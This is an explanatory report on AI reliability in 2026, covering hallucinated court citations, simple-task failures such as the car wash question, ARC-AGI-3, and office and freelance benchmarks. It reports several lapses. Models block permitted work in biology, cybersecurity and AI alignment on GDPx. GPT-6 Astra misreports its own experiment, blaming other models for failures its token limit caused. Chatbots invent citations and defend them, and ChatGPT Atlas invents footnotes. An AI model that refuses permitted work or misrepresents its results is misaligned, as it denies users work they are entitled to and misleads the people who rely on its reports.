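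These are closed-book results on questions chosen for their difficulty, so they exaggerate how often a user with a search tool and an ordinary question will get a false answer. The trend is more informative. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, and the best model still got only 12% wrong. The falsehoods chatbots stated in 2023 or 2025 are therefore old evidence for doubting the capability claims of late 2026.

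### Invented sources in courts and reports

The most thorough public record of hallucinations in professional work comes from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

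That case is an early entry in a database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. He had identified 712 cases by the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). But the quarterly numbers fell over the first three quarters of 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

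The fall may shrink as he finds more cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each case, 944 of the 2,334 are from before 2026, though he knew of only 712 when that year began. That would mean he has since added more than 200 older cases, and he will probably add to the recent quarters too. But lawyers' use of AI is still growing, so even a flat count would mean fewer fabrications per AI-assisted filing.

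No one can calculate an error rate from the database, because no one knows how many filings used AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out any fabrication that nobody noticed. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, and in most of them the AI tool was unknown.

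Some people cite an invented case without asking a chatbot for one. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to the extract in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

Consultants have made the same mistake. In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote a 237-page report for the government on the system for enforcing welfare rules. It cost A$440,000 and contained three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). Deloitte admitted using AI, refunded part of the fee and deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

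Neither Deloitte nor the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report, caught the errors before publication. The department's emails show that it asked Deloitte for an urgent explanation after a journalist got in touch. According to the department's list of corrections, Deloitte had cited a well-known welfare case, *Amato*, in three places under a reference number that belonged to an unrelated migration case. Because the number was real, checking only that it existed would not have revealed the error.

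Deloitte wrote in the corrected version that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). If that is true, the deleted references had not supported the findings. A reader who looked them up to check the reasoning would have found nothing.

### The work of checking

Suppose a report has 50 citations, and each has a 98% chance of being sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.98^50, or 36%. On average, one citation is bad, and the author doesn't know which. If exactly one is bad, checking ten at random gives a 20% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance that the whole list is sound, each citation would need a 99.8% chance of being sound.

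At five minutes a citation, checking all 50 takes over four hours. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out that this checking can easily use up the time AI saved. In practice, bad citations probably cluster on topics the model knows little about, so more than 36% of such reports would have none.

### Whether hallucination can be removed

The proof about rare facts applies only to base models that stay faithful to the statistics of their text, so it does not establish that hallucination is inevitable, as some researchers and journalists have concluded it is. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial exception, a nearly useless program that never hallucinates because it has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Other theorists have shown that a model that goes beyond its training text must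 either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones.

An earlier proof by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which the 2025 paper generalises, also uses a peculiar definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a statement counts as a fact there only if it could occur in the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia lacks, even a new and correct theorem.

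The practical question is how many useful answers a model has to give up to avoid false ones. Gemini 4's 4% rate shows that a strong model can decline to answer most of the questions it would get wrong. No model has reached a rate of zero on hard questions while still answering most of them.

Search helps with the rare facts that models lack, since a model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to have memorised it. But the model can still find the wrong page, misread the right one, or find nothing and guess anyway. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools are probably better, but in an American appeal decided in April 2026, a lawyer who got into trouble over a brief had used CoCounsel, a product of Westlaw's publisher.

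Software is good at catching citations to court cases that don't exist. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the tool can't tell whether a real case supports the point it is cited for. Someone has to read carefully to judge that. Lawyers need another kind of database to catch decisions that a later court overturned, and it takes a lawyer who knows the client to notice that a brief has conceded too much.

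If half the bad citations in the example above were inventions of this kind, the tool would raise the chance of a sound list from 36% to about 61%. The remaining errors would be harder to spot, because every source would be real. Axios suggests that people may stop checking once AI is right often enough. With 98% of citations sound, someone who carefully reads the first 30 sources has a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may well then stop checking.

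## Failures on simple tasks by systems that solve hard ones

The hardest task an AI model can do is a poor guide to how closely its other work needs checking. In early 2026, models that could solve competition mathematics were advising people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to the car wash, which would leave the car behind. People decide how closely to check a colleague's work partly from the hardest thing they have seen the colleague do, and few would recheck the invoices of someone who proves theorems.

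### Why hard and easy come apart

"Hard" usually means hard for people. People find long multiplication hard because they can hold only a few numbers in mind at once, and they find recognising a face easy because the ability evolved over a very long time. Neither reason applies to computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer match adults on intelligence tests than to make it match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

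Training data explains much of this pattern in language models. Many books and websites contain competition problems with worked solutions, and developers add huge numbers of practice problems that a program can mark. People rarely write down that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, because readers already know it.

Familiar wording can also lead a system to apply the wrong pattern. A question that mentions a short distance and offers a choice between walking and driving resembles many questions about health, fuel and parking, and walking is the right answer to most of them. People make the same kind of mistake. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5.

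In 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested for such mistakes in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 school word problems into templates so that a program could swap in new names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions. Adding an irrelevant clause reduced accuracy far more, by up to 65%. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning they had seen in training.

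*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025, tested models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small versions but none beyond a certain size. Alex Lawsen replied within days that 15 disks take 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write out, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The models could write a short program that prints the moves when Lawsen asked for one. These objections explain only some of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out the 31 moves for five disks correctly but failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11.

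### The car wash question

The best-known everyday example of 2026 is a question shared online, which asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models ten times each for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Five models gave the right answer, driving, every time, 33 never did, and 15 gave mixed answers. The overall average was 20% right answers, but hardly any individual models scored close to that.

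The company Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, with seven right answers in ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But 71.5% is the share of people who were right on a single try, while GPT-5's score is how often one model was right over repeated tries. Most people would presumably give the same answer every time, so a typical person is probably more consistent than GPT-5, whether right or wrong.

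Counting right answers can also overstate a model's ability. In a preliminary single run, Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. In the ten later runs it made the same argument and chose walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

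Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.5 was never right and Opus 4.6 always was, but GPT-5 was usually right and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never were. This is probably because Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, under which GPT-5 reasoned before answering and the two later models did not. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of 50 models, 36 of the 49 votes were still for walking.

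*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) attributes the wrong answers to salience bias, in which the explicit number leads models to overlook the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) supports this with a more detailed experiment, which gave seven models a distance of 100 metres and measured how strongly each favoured one answer. Six favoured walking, at odds between about 9 to 1 and a million to 1. Removing or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving.

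The models did take the errand into account. Compared with a trip to a coffee shop, a trip to the car wash multiplied the odds of driving by between 7 and 24,000, depending on the model. But the factor was roughly the same at every distance, so the six failing models still chose walking for short trips and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A person who understood the question would drive at any distance, because the car has to be there to be washed.

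The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was the only one to pass. It preferred driving in all six wordings of the question, but had been right in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test. The two tests used different wording and different ways of reading the answer, which apparently explains the difference in results.

### From a wrong answer to "it does not reason"

IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes AI sceptics who took these answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all. To conclude this, they have to assume something like "anything that can reason gets questions this easy right", which isn't true of people. More than a quarter of Rapidata's respondents chose walking, and nobody thinks that people who get the price of the ball wrong are incapable of reasoning.

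A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that the models do not always reason when a question calls for it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested what would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 do so. With no extra instructions, the model was wrong in all 20 trials. Telling it about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised its success rate to 30%. Telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised the rate to 85%, although these instructions contained no facts about cars. The model already had what it needed to work out the answer, and usually did so once it had to state the goal first.

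*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same four-part instructions led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer in 100 out of 100 runs when used alone. When the instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the model answered correctly in 0% and 30% of runs.

### ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests consist of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The third version, from March 2026, is a collection of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player is told which actions are available but not what they do or what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and another has arms to rotate, extend and retract. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

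The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people, so a model loses marks if it wanders aimlessly before finishing a level. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, recruited about 500 members of the public to set the standard. They had one attempt at each game and the same information as the models, and at least two people beat each game, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

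When the test came out, the leading models scored under 1%, and the usual comparison was with people, who could solve 100% of the games. That comparison was misleading, because the 100% describes what the whole group could solve between them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The gap was still enormous, but it closed within months:

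| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | July 2026 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. It found that the test's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of the record once it grew too long. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long records instead of truncating them. With both features switched on, the model's score on the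 public games nearly tripled, and it produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this finding, but ARC Prize has since adopted the adapted setup and reports results from both. In the standard setup, a model has to decide for itself what to write in its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions, since they provide all the information the games require. The adapted setup is closer to what customers use, and arguably to how people play, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

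GPT-6 Astra therefore scores lower in the standard setup because of what it loses between turns, when only its notes survive. It can work out the rules, since it worked out nearly all of them in the adapted setup. This explanation also fits how its scores varied with the amount of reasoning the testers allowed. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup but never fell below 96.7% in the adapted one.

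Better harnesses do not explain most of the rise, however. In the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. ARC Prize also found that, in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used that to plan. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

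People often quote only one of the two figures. OpenAI cited the 99.9% when it announced GPT-6 Astra, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) stresses that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a special setup. Both figures are sound, but they measure different things, and neither shows that the model can cope with every unfamiliar situation. As ARC Prize points out, the games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. A new employee trying to work out what a client really wants has none of these advantages.

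### Getting better with practice

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models improve at a long game when they play it repeatedly. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness that is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The part that Epoch uses has 21 objectives and takes experienced players two to four hours. A model normally plays ten times and keeps notes, and its score is the better of its last two games.

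In the first results, from July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games and stayed far below an expert, who reached 20 objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) attributes much of the problem to fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also kept choosing similar decks, even though they had plenty of games in which to experiment. A strategy guide that Epoch compared to an answer key raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

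In the autumn, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts. Epoch AI found that it did this by exploiting one overpowered card. This was legitimate, and the best human player had used the same card, but it bypassed the planning that the benchmark was supposed to measure. When Epoch banned the card, the scores of several other leading models fell only slightly, because those models had never worked out how to use it.

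Epoch separates learning from skill by comparing a model's score after ten games with its score when it has only two. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting and other leading models two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. In the newest results, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Leading models now score higher on average than the median human and occasionally match the best.

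The comparison with human learning is rough. Only 13 people completed the experiment, and Epoch measured their progress from their first two games, which didn't count towards their score. It measured the models' progress from a separate run in which they had to do their best immediately. Epoch thinks this difference may exaggerate how much people learned. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, argued that the note-taking arrangements hold the models back.

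### The dispute over general intelligence

In 2026 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, answered an essay in *Nature* that said AI already had human-level intelligence. Their paper, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, starts from the older meaning of general intelligence, which is flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill, and developers with money at stake can train on the benchmark itself or on closely similar data. A high score may therefore not carry over to situations that differ only slightly.

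They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they have never seen, but that doesn't show that they can think abstractly. In a study the three cite, models and people often gave news sources the same rating, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

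The pigeon example also weakens arguments that rely on individual silly mistakes. If a right answer reveals little about the process behind it, a single wrong answer can't reveal much either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have stronger evidence when they compare behaviour across many conditions, as in the study of news sources.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They discounted AI's mathematical results as isolated solutions to problems that were sometimes merely obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. They also wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. The best models now pass ARC-AGI-3, which is close to the test they asked for, with new environments and no instructions. Their main conclusion holds up better, given Epoch's office test results from November.

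The usual reply to Marcus, that simple failures rarely last, has strong evidence behind it. Opus 4.5 always got the car wash question wrong, and the next version, Opus 4.6, always got it right. The winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% to 91% in a year. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) describes a card game that leading models could barely win a few months earlier but now win over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% of the time at the hardest.

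But these are failures that people had publicised or turned into benchmarks, which gave developers a reason to work on them. Less famous ones may last longer, and new ones keep turning up. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 and users' complaints about its failures. A prediction that AI will never manage a particular easy task is likely to be proved wrong soon, but so far it has been correct to predict that the next year's models will still fail at something easy.

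### Telling a repair from a patch

Once a question is famous, a developer can fix a model's failure on it by training on that question, either deliberately or because it now appears widely on the internet. A model that has learned only that people drive to the car wash is no better at noticing unstated requirements. The simplest check is to write new questions with the same structure but different details, such as whether to walk or drive to a garage for new tyres, or to a rental office to return a van.

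The new set also needs questions to which the familiar answer is right, because a badly patched model might advise driving 50 metres for a coffee. Wunderlich's test had no such control, so it can't show why Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten when the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. The smaller model may have solved the problem, or it may just tend to answer "drive". Varying the destination as well as the distance would help to tell these apart, since a model that can solve the problem should recommend driving to the car wash at any distance and walking to a nearby coffee shop.

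Testers also have to keep the new questions out of the training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that, for the first two ARC-AGI tests, the organisers report top scores only on tasks they have not published. Testers also need enough questions, because a model that gets 20 independent new ones right could still have a failure rate as high as 14% on questions of that kind (at 95% confidence). Asking the same question 100 times is no substitute. Sonnet 4.6's 100 right answers out of 100 put its failure rate below about 3% only for that question and that prompt, and it failed most of the time when the prompt was longer.

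Epoch's ban on the overpowered card is the same kind of check, since it shows how well the models play without that one trick. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to judge because a company could build thousands of similar games and train on them without seeing the hidden ones. Scores on *Earthborne Rangers* and *Slay the Spire* rose over the same few months, which suggests that the models improved at more than one kind of puzzle. But all three are games with fixed rules and a score, so ordinary work is a better test of whether a fix is general.

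## Tests of AI agents on real office work

Office work rarely has fixed rules or a score. Someone has to work out what the client needs, find the right files, make something another person can use, and notice if it is wrong. In 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an early test of such work, TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company. Agents had to use the firm's files and message simulated colleagues. Many newer tests use real work done by employees and freelancers, and their results can look contradictory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did as well as human experts on one test of professional tasks, but matched a paid professional on only 2.5% of the projects in another. Tests can disagree this much because they differ in what the agent gets at the start and what counts as success.

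### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand three tasks from his own job to AI in February 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rebuilt the interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's, and some features were missing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey results that Ho supplied. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds, but so many small errors remained that he would rather have started again.

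The third task was clerical work that takes Ho about two hours per article: moving the finished text from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor was over the button that would have sent the draft to more than ten thousand subscribers. Agents have since become better at operating ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, though it took about 40 minutes per task.

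Ho put the chance that an AI would manage each task by the end of 2026 at 5% or 10%. His estimate for the website now looks too low. He expected that by December AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about a day, and he guessed that the website would take a person several days. The best models have since reached that success rate on METR's tests for tasks that take about a working week, so by his reasoning the odds should now be about even. For the article, he had no trend to go by and relied on intuition.

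*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch turned this experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports, a set of tasks that its staff do regularly. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, a new hire's level of context, and a single attempt. People graded the work against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet.

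Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, at 65%. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did poorly even on the well-defined tasks.

GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted its own results when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, each model could use, and it set the limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although the limit had caused them. The percentage was correct, so checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the error, and someone had to ask why so many answers were missing.

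In November, Epoch published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. The two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, but no model met its standard for an employee on any task.

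The two rounds, a month apart, are only roughly comparable. Anthropic's best model rose from 65% to 82%, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. If 11 tasks count equally, each is worth about 9 points, so large changes on two or three could account for the whole 17-point gain. With one attempt per task, luck also affects the scores.

Epoch also changes the tasks. It dropped making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models can do lowers the average score, so comparing scores across rounds would understate progress. It also makes the headline result less surprising, because a model that fails every remaining task may already be able to do some of the dropped ones.

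Comparisons within a round are more reliable than comparisons between rounds. In October, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on Epoch's index (169 to 166), but the two tied on Epoch's tasks. In November, they tied on the index, and Claude was well ahead on the tasks. Both times, Claude did better at Epoch's work than its benchmark scores would suggest.

### Why 65% is still a fail

A model could average 65% by doing 65% of tasks perfectly and failing the rest completely, or by meeting 65% of the requirements on every task. Epoch's results are much closer to the second case, in which a manager would have to fix the work on every task. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision every time if a person had submitted it.

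The missed requirements may also be the harder ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Suppose a report meets 13 of its 20 requirements, including the right length, working links and a labelled chart. If one of the seven it misses is a conclusion that follows from the data, meeting the other 13 is of little use. The editor also doesn't know in advance which seven are missing, so they have to check all 20.

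Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which AI models, by late 2025, did "minimally sufficient" work, a 7 on the study's scale, on roughly 65% of tasks. Epoch's figure is the same number, but it measures the share of requirements met, and to a higher standard. When the MIT researchers raised the pass mark to 9, or "superior", the chance of success never exceeded 50% at any task length. An office that needs a passable meeting summary could therefore get good use out of a model that Epoch would not trust with a research report.

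Epoch's conditions are arguably harsher than those its own staff work under. Ho usually gets many helpful comments on his drafts, and few employees have to finish everything in one attempt without talking to anyone. Feedback can fix a bad draft, as it did with Mollick's literature course, though Ho found with Opus 4.5 that it doesn't always. Epoch tested whether it could hand over a task and stop checking the result, and for these tasks it could not. The tests don't measure how useful a model is to somebody who supervises it.

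### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects, mostly from online freelance platforms, that people had already completed for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, developed it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations, audio, data analysis and web applications. An agent gets the client's original brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

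When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5% of the projects, or six. *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find*, a version of a Washington Post report, gives the main causes of failure as poor-quality work in nearly half of the projects, incomplete work in more than a third, and basic technical problems, such as corrupt files, in nearly one in five. One project called for an interactive dashboard based on the World Happiness Report, and the agents' versions looked adequate only at first glance. Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, told The Washington Post (2026) that current models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs in the economy".

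The rate then rose quickly. The newest results here are from July 2026, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some outlets give 16.1% for Fable 5, including *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and Human Progress, which reproduces an early version of the announcement. No whole number of projects out of 240 comes to 16.1%, but 38 out of 236 does, so the early figure may have left out four projects. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty from having only 240 projects, which is about five points either way.

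Older figures have caused more confusion. HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported in mid-2026 that the rate had barely moved and was still under 5%. Within weeks, Fable 5 scored more than three times as high. In November, a reader commenting on Epoch's results still gave 2.5% as the best score. The July figure is now old too, since it predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

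Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics chip when the work required one. It also added a critic, a second agent that opens the finished files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

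The better harness therefore explains an unknown part of the jump from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. It is less likely to explain why Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8, because both had the same kind of harness and the larger budget mostly offset Fable 5's higher price. Freelancers also revise their work before sending it, so the critic makes the test more realistic. But a company that gives an agent one instruction and takes the first result shouldn't expect results as good as the July scores.

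Even Fable 5's better projects often fell short of professional quality. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut (a pointed oval). Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety also shows Fable 5's work on an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and on a bathroom renovation, and judges that no client would have accepted any of the three.

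The automation rate measures how often AI can match a professional, which may be a stricter standard than some clients need. A small business might accept a slightly worse animation for $150, particularly if it would otherwise have none. An agent whose work is always a little worse than the professional's would have an automation rate of zero but could still take a lot of business from freelancers.

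### Longer projects are not harder

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This measure relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which holds well enough for software. On the freelance projects, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were about the same or slightly higher for work that had taken professionals longer.

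In METR's formula, β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is zero, the model has the same chance of success at every length. A model that succeeds on 16% of projects, whether they take one hour or forty, therefore has no 50% horizon. If β is negative, success rises with length, and the formula would give a length above which the model usually succeeds, the opposite of what a horizon is meant to measure.

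The kind of work matters more than its length in this collection. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music or try out a real-time video game fairly quickly, but current models can't do either properly. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours. If the longer projects include more programming and the shorter ones more audio, the success rate could fall with length within each kind of work and still look flat overall. The best model had only 38 successes, so dividing the projects by both kind and length would leave too few successes in each group to tell whether this is happening.

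The result is consistent with METR's finding that models can complete much longer software tasks than they could a year ago, but it is a reason not to extend that finding to other jobs. A model that can finish a week of programming may fail at an afternoon of sound editing, and a manager can't use the time a project used to take people to predict whether the model will fail at it.

### What the agent gets and how testers grade it

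GPT-5.2 is the clearest example of how much results depend on the test. It scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index but, according to Epoch AI, matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks.

GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, mostly jobs that people do on a computer. In one task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the model is a police firearms training coordinator who has to write a formal report to the chief about buying new rifles. Experts then compare the model's report with one from a professional. Ho calls tasks like this "clean" because somebody has already decided what the work is and gathered what it requires. In an office, much of the job is doing that preparation. Many of the freelance projects also need 3D or video software, which GPT-5.2 was probably much worse at using than it was at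 writing reports.

APEX-Agents requires more searching than freelance projects, which usually give the agent the relevant files and ask for a finished product. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its tasks from scratch. According to Epoch AI, the agent gets a simulated workplace with files and applications, many of them irrelevant, and has to find what it needs. About 90% of the tasks end in a written answer, which testers grade against a rubric, so the agent seldom has to produce a polished file.

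Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing a benchmark's occupations by their share of the economy, because much ordinary work doesn't justify the price of the strongest models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields in which they think those models will matter most, including chip design, law, finance, biology and cybersecurity. When they released GDPx on 1 November, the best model scored 12%. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

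Those scores are low partly by design, since a test on which every model does well can't separate new models from old ones. Law and finance tasks also earn full marks or nothing by default. Refusals lower the scores too, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have safety filters that sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and a blocked task earns no marks. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both rankings defensible. A customer who needs help with biology can't use a model that refuses, but the refusal is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

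In July, news outlets reported on a University of California, Berkeley benchmark of professional tasks, apparently Agents' Last Exam. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) put the success rate at about one in four. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reported that models averaged 2.6% on the most difficult tasks. The models included GPT-5.5, so these results are also several generations old.

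Other tests simulate the office's software so that a program can do the grading. Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted one called EnterpriseOps-Gym, in which an agent carries out procedures in areas such as human resources and customer service. The grade depends only on the final state of the databases. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which duties change and the agent has to follow the organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

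| Test | What the percentage measures | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | Requirements met, by an employee's standard | about 82%, Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
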